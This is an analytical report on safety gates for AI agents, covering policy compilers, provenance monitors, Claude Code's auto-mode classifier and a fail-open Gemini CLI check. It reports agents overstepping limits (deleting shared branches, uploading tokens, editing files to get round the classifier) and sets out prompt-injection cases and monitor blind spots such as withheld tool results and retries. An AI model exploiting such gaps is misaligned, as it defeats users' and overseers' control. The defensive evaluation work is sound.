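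That reason is weak for a real airline. As Saltzer and Schroeder argued, people soon notice a wrongful refusal, but a wrongful approval causes the same silent error that the gates are meant to prevent. The paper also states that a gate blocks the forbidden change whenever its rule applies, but with this setting that is true only for inputs that don't crash the gate.

Failing open also avoids few of the wrongful blocks that worried the authors. All 60 in the table came from gates that ran normally but gave the wrong answer, because a gate that crashes blocks nothing. In the retail test, a badly written gate rejected corrected calls that the tool would have accepted, and failing open did not help because the gate never crashed. A better way to reduce wrongful blocks is to check each gate's verdicts before using the gate, as the authors did afterwards with their table of blocked calls.

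### Compiling a written policy into rules

An engineer had to write each of those gates by hand. Many companies already have written policies, and Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns such a document into rules for a gate. It works in four steps:

1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It must choose from a fixed list of conditions that a person has prepared, such as "the customer has confirmed". The compiler repeats this step five times and keeps only rules that most of the runs produced.
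3. A program checks whether each candidate could work, and repairs or rejects the ones that couldn't.
4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

After that, the gate needs no language model, and a decision takes about 3 microseconds.

A rule can be a prohibition, which blocks a call while a condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks a call until a condition holds. If a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a prohibition lets it through, just as ScopeGate's early test for excessive amounts let through "not a number". The compiler therefore gives priority to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

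The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If planted text leads the agent to claim that the user has approved a transfer, the claim has no effect. Each confirmation covers only one attempt. When a booking failed because of a formatting error and the agent tried again without asking, the gate blocked the second attempt. *Agenra* similarly counts an approved call against a quota even if the tool then fails.

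The third step is necessary because the model often writes rules that can't work. The retail policy requires agents to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no agent could have helped anyone. The compiler detected the deadlock using its table of the tools that can satisfy each condition, and exempted those two tools. Other faulty rules required confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status, or included a condition about an input that the tool doesn't have.

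For the airline policy, 29 of 79 candidate rules had defects of this kind, and 10 rules remained after the compiler merged duplicates. For the retail policy, 7 of 53 were defective and 5 rules remained. When Yu and colleagues ran the compiler with all its checks turned off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules it produced could not function.

A rule can pass all these checks and still misstate the policy. In a trial with a telephone company's policy, the model turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by applying the rules to recorded conversations of an agent without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

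The replay flags a rule only if it would block at least 90% of such calls to a tool, so it can miss smaller mistakes. For example, the airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets customers upgrade the cabin. The compiled rule blocks both, yet it passed every check. All 15 refusals sampled from successful conversations blocked attempts to change only the cabin.

### What the compiled rules stop and what they cost

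Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, as the agent. They measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, because the compiled rules would miss any violation they didn't cover. With the gate, the share of the agent's changes to airline records that broke the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). In the retail shop, it fell from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582).

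The first airline figure partly reflects a strict reading of the policy, under which a customer must confirm every change separately. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the rate without the gate is 36.8%, and the rate with it is still 2.6%. With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes, but its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. The retail agent's success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%. Neither difference is statistically significant for single attempts, but the airline agent became significantly more likely to solve the same task two, three or four times in a row.

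Yu and colleagues also compared the gate with other defenses against prompt injection, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. All the agents used the same model.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Marking untrusted text for the model | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
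| Limiting the tools for each task | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, with rules that a model writes for each task | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The zero in the last row reflects real refusals. The agent attempted the attacker's call in 122 of 288 attack runs, and the gate refused it every time. However, the benchmark counts only attacks that reach their stated goal, so the zero excludes 8 runs in which the planted text led the agent to pay somebody already in the account's history. The gate allowed those payments because the policy permits payments to known recipients.

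AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one and revised it after an early version blocked legitimate banking tasks. The airline and retail results are stronger evidence because those policies came with the benchmark. The compiler's code is proprietary, so other researchers can inspect the rules but can't reproduce them.

The last column of the table shows how much the gate lowers performance when nobody is attacking. The drop was about 8 points in banking and ranged from 5 to 76 points in AgentDojo's other three settings.

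| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Tasks completed without an attack, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel booking | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The losses are statistically significant in office work and Slack but not in banking and travel. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the variation to a single kind of rule, which lets an agent act only on recipients, files or web addresses that the user has named. Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay, but a Slack user might ask the agent to summarize an article that Bob posted and send it to the team. The agent finds the article's address in a message, which is also where an attacker would plant one, and the rule can't distinguish the article's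 address from a planted one.

This makes the gate a good choice for payments and close to useless for a messaging assistant. In office work, it prevented attacks that otherwise succeeded 7.3% of the time, but it lowered the task completion rate by 22.5 points when there was no attack. That is worthwhile only if an attack is rare enough to make the interruptions tolerable and harmful enough to justify them. Many offices would probably turn the gate off.

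### Rules that depend on earlier events

The text of an email and the current database don't show whether the agent took the content from a confidential file ten minutes earlier. Muruaga's gate handles such cases by blocking prohibited combinations of calls within a session. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that records every message, tool call and tool result and also links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it.

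Policy authors write FORGE's rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. The statement to the left of the `:-` sign is true if everything to the right of it is true. The paper's main example stops an agent from sending secrets to outsiders under the influence of untrusted text. With shortened names, it looks like this:

```
Tainted(x) :- Untrusted(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

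Secret(x)  :- Sensitive(x).
Secret(x)  :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).

Deny(x)    :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), Secret(x).
```

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document (event 3), then reads a confidential file (event 5), and then tries to email the outside address (event 6). FORGE evaluates the email as follows:

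1. Event 3 is untrusted, so it is tainted.
2. Event 6 depends on event 3, so the email is tainted too.
3. Event 5 is sensitive, so it counts as secret.
4. Event 6 depends on event 5, so the email counts as secret too.
5. The email is going to an outsider, so all three conditions of the last rule hold and FORGE blocks it.

The second and fourth lines of code refer to themselves, which lets a label pass along a chain of any length. If one agent summarizes the supplier's document and another writes an email from the summary, the email is still tainted.

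FORGE would allow the email if the agent had read only the supplier's document, because the email would not count as secret. It would also allow the email if the agent had read only the confidential file. The rule stops leaks that untrusted text might have caused, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending a secret to the wrong person by mistake.

Rules over events can also enforce the order of work. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a rule that blocks a coding agent from publishing code until a security scanner has passed every recent edit. A scan from before an edit doesn't count for that edit, and FORGE checks the scanner's output, so the agent can't satisfy the rule just by claiming that the code passed.

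FORGE has no access to the model's internals, so it treats each reply as depending on everything earlier in the conversation. This is cautious but blocks more than necessary. After the agent has read both the supplier's document and the confidential file, FORGE would block any email from that conversation to an outsider, even one that only confirms a meeting.

Palumbo and colleagues measured how such rules affect security and task completion on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. All the agents received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. With the reminder alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 83.7% of tasks when there was no attack. A strict policy, which refuses any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, cut successful attacks to 0.6% but also cut task completion to 33.2%. A finer policy checks where a call's important values,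 such as the recipient's address, came from. Under this policy, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks. The finer policy therefore recovered more than half of the lost tasks with almost no loss of security, but task completion was still 21 percentage points lower than with the reminder alone.

On τ²-bench, where a forbidden change can make a task fail, FORGE did not lower the success rate. The average across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. This agrees with the airline results of Reddy and colleagues, and with newer models.

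### Missing rules and false facts

All these gates enforce only what somebody has written down. In the retail test of NOMOS, 21 of the 40 violations that got through broke two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. One clause limits where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. The gate's log doesn't record these violations, because the gate never objected to them. Yu and colleagues had also missed both clauses when they wrote the checking rules by hand. After an audit revealed the gap and they added the clauses to the checker, the measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

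FORGE had a similar gap in AgentDojo's travel setting. A user asked for a hotel in Paris within a price limit, but the agent read a planted instruction to book the most expensive one for the same dates. The policy had no rule about prices, so FORGE allowed the booking.

Testing rules against past behavior can also miss mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues used a language model to translate the airline policy into Datalog five times, and revised each translation until it agreed with the same model's verdicts on recorded conversations. One translation then blocked a valid cancellation in all five attempts at a task, because it required every customer to give a reason that insurance covers. The policy requires this only of customers who rely on their insurance. The recorded conversations contained only three attempted cancellations, all of which broke the policy, so even a rule that blocked every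 cancellation would have agreed with them.

Even a correct rule gives the wrong answer if its facts are false. The airline gate caught the customer's lie about the booking time because it used the time in the database, but it would also use that time if it were wrong. NOMOS's banking rule similarly relies on the account's transaction history. If an outsider can get into that history, for example by sending an unexpected payment, the gate treats the outsider as a known recipient. AgentDojo's attacks can't add transactions, so the 0% success rate doesn't cover this case. Yu and colleagues recommend narrower rules, which could count only people the account holder has already paid or ask the account holder to confirm, but they have not tested any.

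## Claude Code's change from human approval to a classifier

A coding agent can run any command that a programmer could type, so nobody can write a rule for each one in advance, as an airline can for each kind of cancellation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore began with a person as its gate. It asked the user to approve or refuse each file edit and each shell command, a line of text that can start any program on the computer.

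### How users wore down the human gate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts in early 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97% by August. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. But users rejected 39% of the longer plans that Claude presented and only 3% of the individual requests. Although a plan gives people more to disagree with, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the smaller prompts no longer got much attention.

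Many users also got rid of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with them off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that allows certain shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users had a rule that allows every command. Another 43% had one that allows an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly everything because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives. Between one and two percent of users had only narrow rules.

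This gate held every action it was supposed to hold, but its users either approved the actions with little scrutiny or switched the gate off.

The harm that human approval was meant to prevent was real. Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases where agents deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a company computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic calls this behavior "overeager", meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would have approved.

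### How auto mode decides

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, takes over the user's job of approving actions. To save time and money, only some actions reach it. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching code, go ahead at once. So do commands that match the user's own narrow rules. Claude Code suspends the very broad rules while auto mode is on, because otherwise the classifier would never receive the most dangerous commands.
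2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, on the reasoning that a developer can review and undo them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

Even a narrow rule that allows a command can let through a harmful variant of it. Anthropic therefore offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which adds a short wait for each one. Fixed rules that forbid a command apply before the classifier runs, and the classifier can't override them.

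The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model receives the same input with a different final instruction and reasons step by step before it decides. The classifier blocks the action only if the second stage also decides against it.

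The policy is a list of rules in ordinary English. In March it had more than twenty rules against actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, disabling logs or sending internal data to outsiders. A command that matches no rule generally goes ahead, so the policy is closer to default allow than to default deny. The user can override most rules by asking for the specific action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which overwrites a repository's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. Anthropic has since made the rule against sending data to outsiders absolute, so a user who wants to send it must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

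A user can also add a restriction by telling the agent, for example, not to publish any code yet. The classifier rereads the conversation at every check and treats the instruction as a reason to block actions that would violate it. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to fit the model's limits, which may remove the instruction. Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends a fixed rule for users who need a guarantee.

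Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its tools. Without the explanations, the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user has already agreed. Withholding the results protects against prompt injection, because planted text usually arrives in a file or a web page. If a web page tells the agent to send the user's passwords to some address, the classifier doesn't receive the page, but it does receive the command to send the passwords, which the user never requested.

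Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Because of this omission, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to give the classifier some of the missing facts. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private.

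When the agent delegates work to a second agent, the classifier checks the assignment before the second agent starts. Inside the second agent, the assignment replaces the user's request, so a task the user never wanted would look authorized. This is the same confused-deputy problem as when the finance agent pays a refund because another agent told it to.

### Refusals that cost one retry

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent as the result of its tool call. The result includes the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. The user does not have to do anything. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this, and the agent asked the user what to do next.

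Letting the agent retry after a block makes the gate's mistakes much less disruptive. If the gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, as Anthropic measured, a long session with 250 harmless calls will have one mistaken block on average. If every block ended the session, and mistaken blocks fell at random, about 63% of such sessions would fail because of one. With a retry, the agent usually finds another way and the user loses a little time.

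Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If the gate misses 17% of dangerous actions and an agent makes three independent attempts, there is a 43% chance that at least one succeeds in passing the gate. The true figure should be lower because real attempts are not independent, and a classifier that has blocked an action once will probably block it again. Retries still need a limit, which Anthropic set at 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode then pauses and the user gets the old prompts back. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

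Nobody is there to answer a prompt in an unattended run. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit on refusals. By November, according to Anthropic, it instead refused the action and let the agent continue. This prevents a few mistaken refusals from ending an overnight job, but it also removes what Anthropic had described as the backstop against an agent that keeps trying to get a result the user doesn't want.

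### When the classifier gives no verdict

Auto mode mostly fails closed. According to Anthropic's guide to error messages, an action doesn't run if the classifier is overloaded, times out or returns something that Claude Code can't read. During an outage, the agent can still read files and edit the project, because those actions don't need the classifier, but it can't test the code it writes.

When a conversation grows too long for the classifier, Claude Code asks the user in some interactive sessions and refuses the action in unattended runs. Auto mode fails open in one case. When a second agent finishes its work, the classifier is supposed to review that work before the first agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, the report arrives anyway, with a warning that someone should verify it. The risk is limited because the second agent's individual actions have already been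 through the gate.

The guide and its version notes also describe failures that had nothing to do with the action under review:

- In earlier versions, an expired login token made every request to the classifier fail, and auto mode denied every action it had to check until the token was renewed. Claude Code now renews the token and tries again.
- On Amazon's cloud, a customer's account may lack permission to use the classifier's model. Every retry then fails until an administrator grants it.
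- A separate safety filter on Anthropic's servers may object to something earlier in the conversation and refuse the classifier's request. Claude Code denies the action, but tells the agent that nobody has judged it unsafe. Retrying doesn't help, because the conversation still contains the same text.

In many sessions, Anthropic's server now checks actions as part of the request that produces them. If ten responses in a row contain no verdict, Claude Code stops the agent's turn. Before this limit was added, the agent could keep proposing actions and having them refused indefinitely. A user who can't wait can switch to manual approval at any time, which serves as break-glass access.

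It is hard to tell how much these failures bother people. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed users at three companies for *Running auto mode in production*, published on Anthropic's website. They discuss ordinary refusals, but none mentions an outage. At the payroll company Gusto, roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one refusal, and an engineer there found the refusals sensible and well explained. Anthropic takes the 10% as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many refusals were correct.

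### The trade between false alarms and misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the launch. One contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. Another contained 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
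|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage alone would block 850, and the two stages together block 40. Suppose another 10 calls are dangerous. The first stage alone would stop about nine of them, and the two stages together would stop about eight. The second stage therefore prevents 810 mistaken refusals but lets through about one more dangerous call. Even with both stages, 40 of the about 48 refusals are mistakes.

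Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the action. A single leaked password can do more damage than 810 retries. But if a gate wrongly refused one call in twelve, users would probably go back to switching it off.

The 17% is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

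A gate that stops 83% of overeager actions is a large improvement for users who had turned off all prompts, but it may be worse than manual approval for those who actually read every command. Anthropic therefore doesn't recommend it as a substitute for careful review of important infrastructure.

### Anthropic's evidence that the classifier beats people

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and it has since done the same for interactive sessions on its other plans. To support the change, it published several comparisons, all of which it had run or commissioned.

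The most direct was an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

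| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, the two would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The experiment also gives the best measurement of approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed the same.

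The testers had little reason to be careful, however, because the code wasn't theirs and a lost file or stolen password wouldn't have hurt them. Developers working on their own projects might do better, although they would have to improve a lot on 13.6% to match the classifier. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is in judging actions that may or may not fall within what the user asked for. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it can't show how often the classifier would have interrupted harmless work.

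Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

Two things weaken this comparison. It covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, so the percentages don't apply to sessions in general. More importantly, users chose their own mode. The Gusto engineer who found the refusals sensible also told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode for production systems and checks each call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because they include more of the work where such accidents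 can happen.

For a harder test, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Among those, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

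The total includes the attacks that Anthropic had studied, which makes the result look slightly better. If the original classifier also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the improved one would miss just under 8% of them. Anthropic warns that these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so neither percentage predicts the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't report whether the improved classifier blocks more harmless actions, which is one likely drawback of the changes.

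Trajectory Labs, another company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But in the same evaluation, attacks on Anthropic's latest models with auto mode off succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Since the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the gate, the test provides very little evidence of how well the gate works. The developer Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation.

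### Independent tests

Ji, Li and colleagues had tested auto mode in April, without Anthropic's involvement, and got much worse results (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but not its limits. The agent had to cancel computing jobs, delete old files or branches, or restart services, and the items it was allowed to touch had names very similar to those it had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster that also held other people's jobs. Each request had a fixed list of the items the user had authorized.

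The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another model compared each action with the list. A person checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
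| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The last row follows from auto mode's design, which lets the agent edit project files without a check. In the test, the lists of jobs and stored files were themselves files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting something, it often edited the list instead, which had the same effect. Ji and colleagues point out that the agent was using the tool it had available and wasn't trying to evade the gate.

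The test probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary programming, because most companies don't keep their list of running jobs in a file that a coding agent can edit. The problem is more serious for the many teams that configure their servers through files in a repository, where an edit can later change a live system. Version control lets them undo the edit, but only if somebody looks at it in time.

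The middle row is the fairer measure of the classifier, and its 70.3% is still far above Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues stress that the two rates don't contradict each other. Anthropic's 52 actions came from everyday work, in which an agent occasionally exceeds its authorization, often conspicuously. The stress test consists almost entirely of actions that are hard to judge. More than half were unsafe, and an unauthorized action often differed from an authorized one by only a few characters in a name. To tell them apart, the classifier would need to be told which jobs belong to the user, but that information is in the tool results, which Anthropic withholds from it.

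Even so, the stress test included tasks that Anthropic had said auto mode was designed for. Its March post gives the example of an agent that is told "cancel my job", picks the closest match by name and gets blocked. In the test, auto mode missed 17 of 32 unsafe cancellations.

The classifier seemed to react to how alarming a command looked. It blocked 9.2% of safe actions when requests involved less important systems and 34.8% when they involved production systems, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Some of the wrongful blocks came from retries. After the classifier blocked the agent from restarting several services together, the agent tried them one at a time, and each new block counted as another error.

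Measured over whole tasks, the gate made little difference. The agent finished 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any gate. That is a difference of four tasks, and the test ran each task only once. The classifier has also changed since April. It now usually runs on a newer model, and its rules explicitly forbid commands that affect other users' jobs on a shared cluster.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, looked at a different gap in the classifier's information. The common programming command `make clean && make` is meant to delete old build files and then rebuild a program, but a project file called the Makefile determines what it deletes. It may remove only temporary files in one project and also the source code in another. A gate that checks only the command's text can't distinguish these cases.

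Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool with an innocent name destroys a file. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the gate blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe twins. They replaced the classifier with their own gate, Caper, which runs each command in a sealed environment and records what it does to files and which network connections it attempts. A model uses this record to allow or block the command. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the environment to its earlier state. With Caper, harm fell to 6.9% of the dangerous tasks, and wrongful blocks fell to 2.0% of the safe twins.

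Giving Caper's model a record of effects reduced both kinds of error, which a stricter gate would not have done. When the researchers gave the model the whole conversation but no record, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm and the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the record, the figures were 7.8% and 1.0%. These results fit the view in *Kairos* that the trade-off comes from what the monitor doesn't know.

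The researchers designed both Caper and this set of tasks, so the tasks suit it. On 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark by other researchers, the same replacement lowered the share that ended in harm by much less, from 14.8% to 10.0%. Neither the agent nor the classifier ran on a Claude model in these tests, so the percentages don't describe the product that Anthropic's customers use. Caper can't take back anything that has left the computer, so its sealed environment has no network access. A typical decision took about three seconds with or without the record of effects.

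### Isolation as the firm boundary

In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a way to bypass auto mode. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that the classifier is a best-effort convenience and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation together with limits on network access.

Anthropic's own publications take the same position. An engineering post on containment concedes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate" and describes sandboxes, virtual machines and network controls as a way to limit what an agent can do at all. *Permission modes* also distinguishes the mode, which determines whether an action needs approval, from isolation, which determines what the action can reach once it runs. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, already recommended using the feature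 in isolated environments.

The classifier and the sandbox can work together. If a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, shell commands have no network access by default. The agent must name the internet addresses that a command needs, and the classifier reviews them along with the command. If the classifier approves, the sandbox opens those addresses for that command only. A mistaken approval can still give a command access to an address it shouldn't reach, but the command can't reach any address the agent didn't name. This protection depends on correct configuration, and misconfigured networks contributed to the 2026 incidents in which security tests reached real systems.

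Customers add their own fixed rules. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands, and Gusto sends its agents' MCP calls through a separate proxy with narrow permissions.

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Anthropic's published comparisons of auto mode with human reviewers cover only Claude Code, where version control can reverse many mistakes, but it can't undo a message that has reached its recipient. At the healthcare company Garner Health, the platform engineering manager had already set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

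## Safety checks that allow an action when they break: Gemini CLI and 39 other agents

Claude Code blocks an action if its classifier returns unreadable output. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check of the same kind, but it allows the action in that case. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (October 2026) describes this check in a study of 40 open-source agents, each with more than 5,000 GitHub stars. They include coding tools, research assistants, personal assistants and trading programs.

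The researchers found 496 call sites, where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. At these sites, 48% of the model outputs determine what the program does next or run as code. In 73% of those cases, only the program or another model uses the output, so no person sees it before it takes effect and the program's own check is the only gate.

### How to find a check that isn't there

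A missing check leaves no trace in the code. To find one, the researchers needed a separate account of what each call site ought to check. They produced it with four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. A specification agent reads the code and describes the call site's job, leaving out how the code does it.
2. A derivation agent receives only this description and lists the conditions that the call site should enforce. It must justify each condition with an example of a failure that could happen without it, and no condition may reject a legitimate reply.
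3. An extraction agent receives only the code and lists the conditions that it does enforce.
4. A comparison agent matches the two lists. It marks each expected condition as satisfied, partly covered, enforced too late or too weakly, missing, or contradicted by the code.

The derivation agent never sees the code, because an analyst who reads the code first tends to miss what the code leaves out. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem when their handwritten checker left out the same two clauses that were missing from the gate it was meant to check.

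Three of the researchers then reviewed the results. Two labeled each item independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. They reviewed every item in most steps and a random sample in the two largest, making 17,428 judgments in all. They reviewed the lists of expected conditions without seeing the code.

### Gemini CLI's policy enforcer

The check in Gemini CLI, which the study calls a policy enforcer, uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model must answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". The check matches Conseca, a feature described in Gemini CLI's configuration guide, which uses a model to write and enforce a policy based on the user's request. Conseca is off by default.

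*Context is Key for Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), by two Google employees, introduced Conseca as a research design. In that version, a model writes a policy for each task, but ordinary code enforces it. If Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy might let it send mail only from Alice, to addresses at her company and with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbid it to delete anything. The model that writes the policy sees Alice's request and a list of addresses, but not the emails, which could contain planted text. On average, the agent completed 12 of 20 test tasks with these policies and 14 without any.

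Gemini CLI's enforcer also uses a model to reach a verdict on each call, and the request to the model can time out or return nonsense.

Suppose the agent, while tidying a project, proposes to delete a folder that the user still needs. The enforcer sends the proposal to the model. If the request fails, the enforcer returns "allow", and it does the same if the reply is empty or unreadable. Five of the enforcer's six return paths allow the call. If the policy has no entry for the tool, the model checks the call against an empty policy, which provides little basis for rejecting it.

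Gemini CLI has two later guards that should catch such failures. Both refuse the action if a safety checker throws an error, which interrupts the program until other code catches it. But the enforcer has already caught the error and replaced it with an ordinary "allow", so the guards receive the same result as after a real approval and don't refuse the action.

The remedy is to let the errors reach the guards. In simplified form:

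```
check(call):
    rules = policy entry for call.tool
    if there are no rules:
        return ASK_USER
    reply = ask_model(call, rules)    # if this fails, the error passes on
    if reply is exactly ALLOW, DENY or ASK_USER:
        return reply
    throw CheckFailed                 # empty or unreadable reply

guard(call):
    try:
        verdict = check(call)
    on any error:
        return DENY
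    if verdict is ASK_USER and no user is present:
        return DENY
    return verdict
```

Here an action can go ahead without the user's approval only if the model has returned "allow". But the agent can't use its tools while the check is failing. In an interactive session, the guard could prompt the user for approval instead of refusing.

Two things limit the harm from the current version. If the whole model service is down, the agent can't propose actions either, so the risk comes from failures that affect only the check. The enforcer is also an extra layer, so when it fails open, users who have kept the usual confirmation prompts have the same protection as those who never turned it on. Users who turned it on so they could do without those prompts lose more protection.

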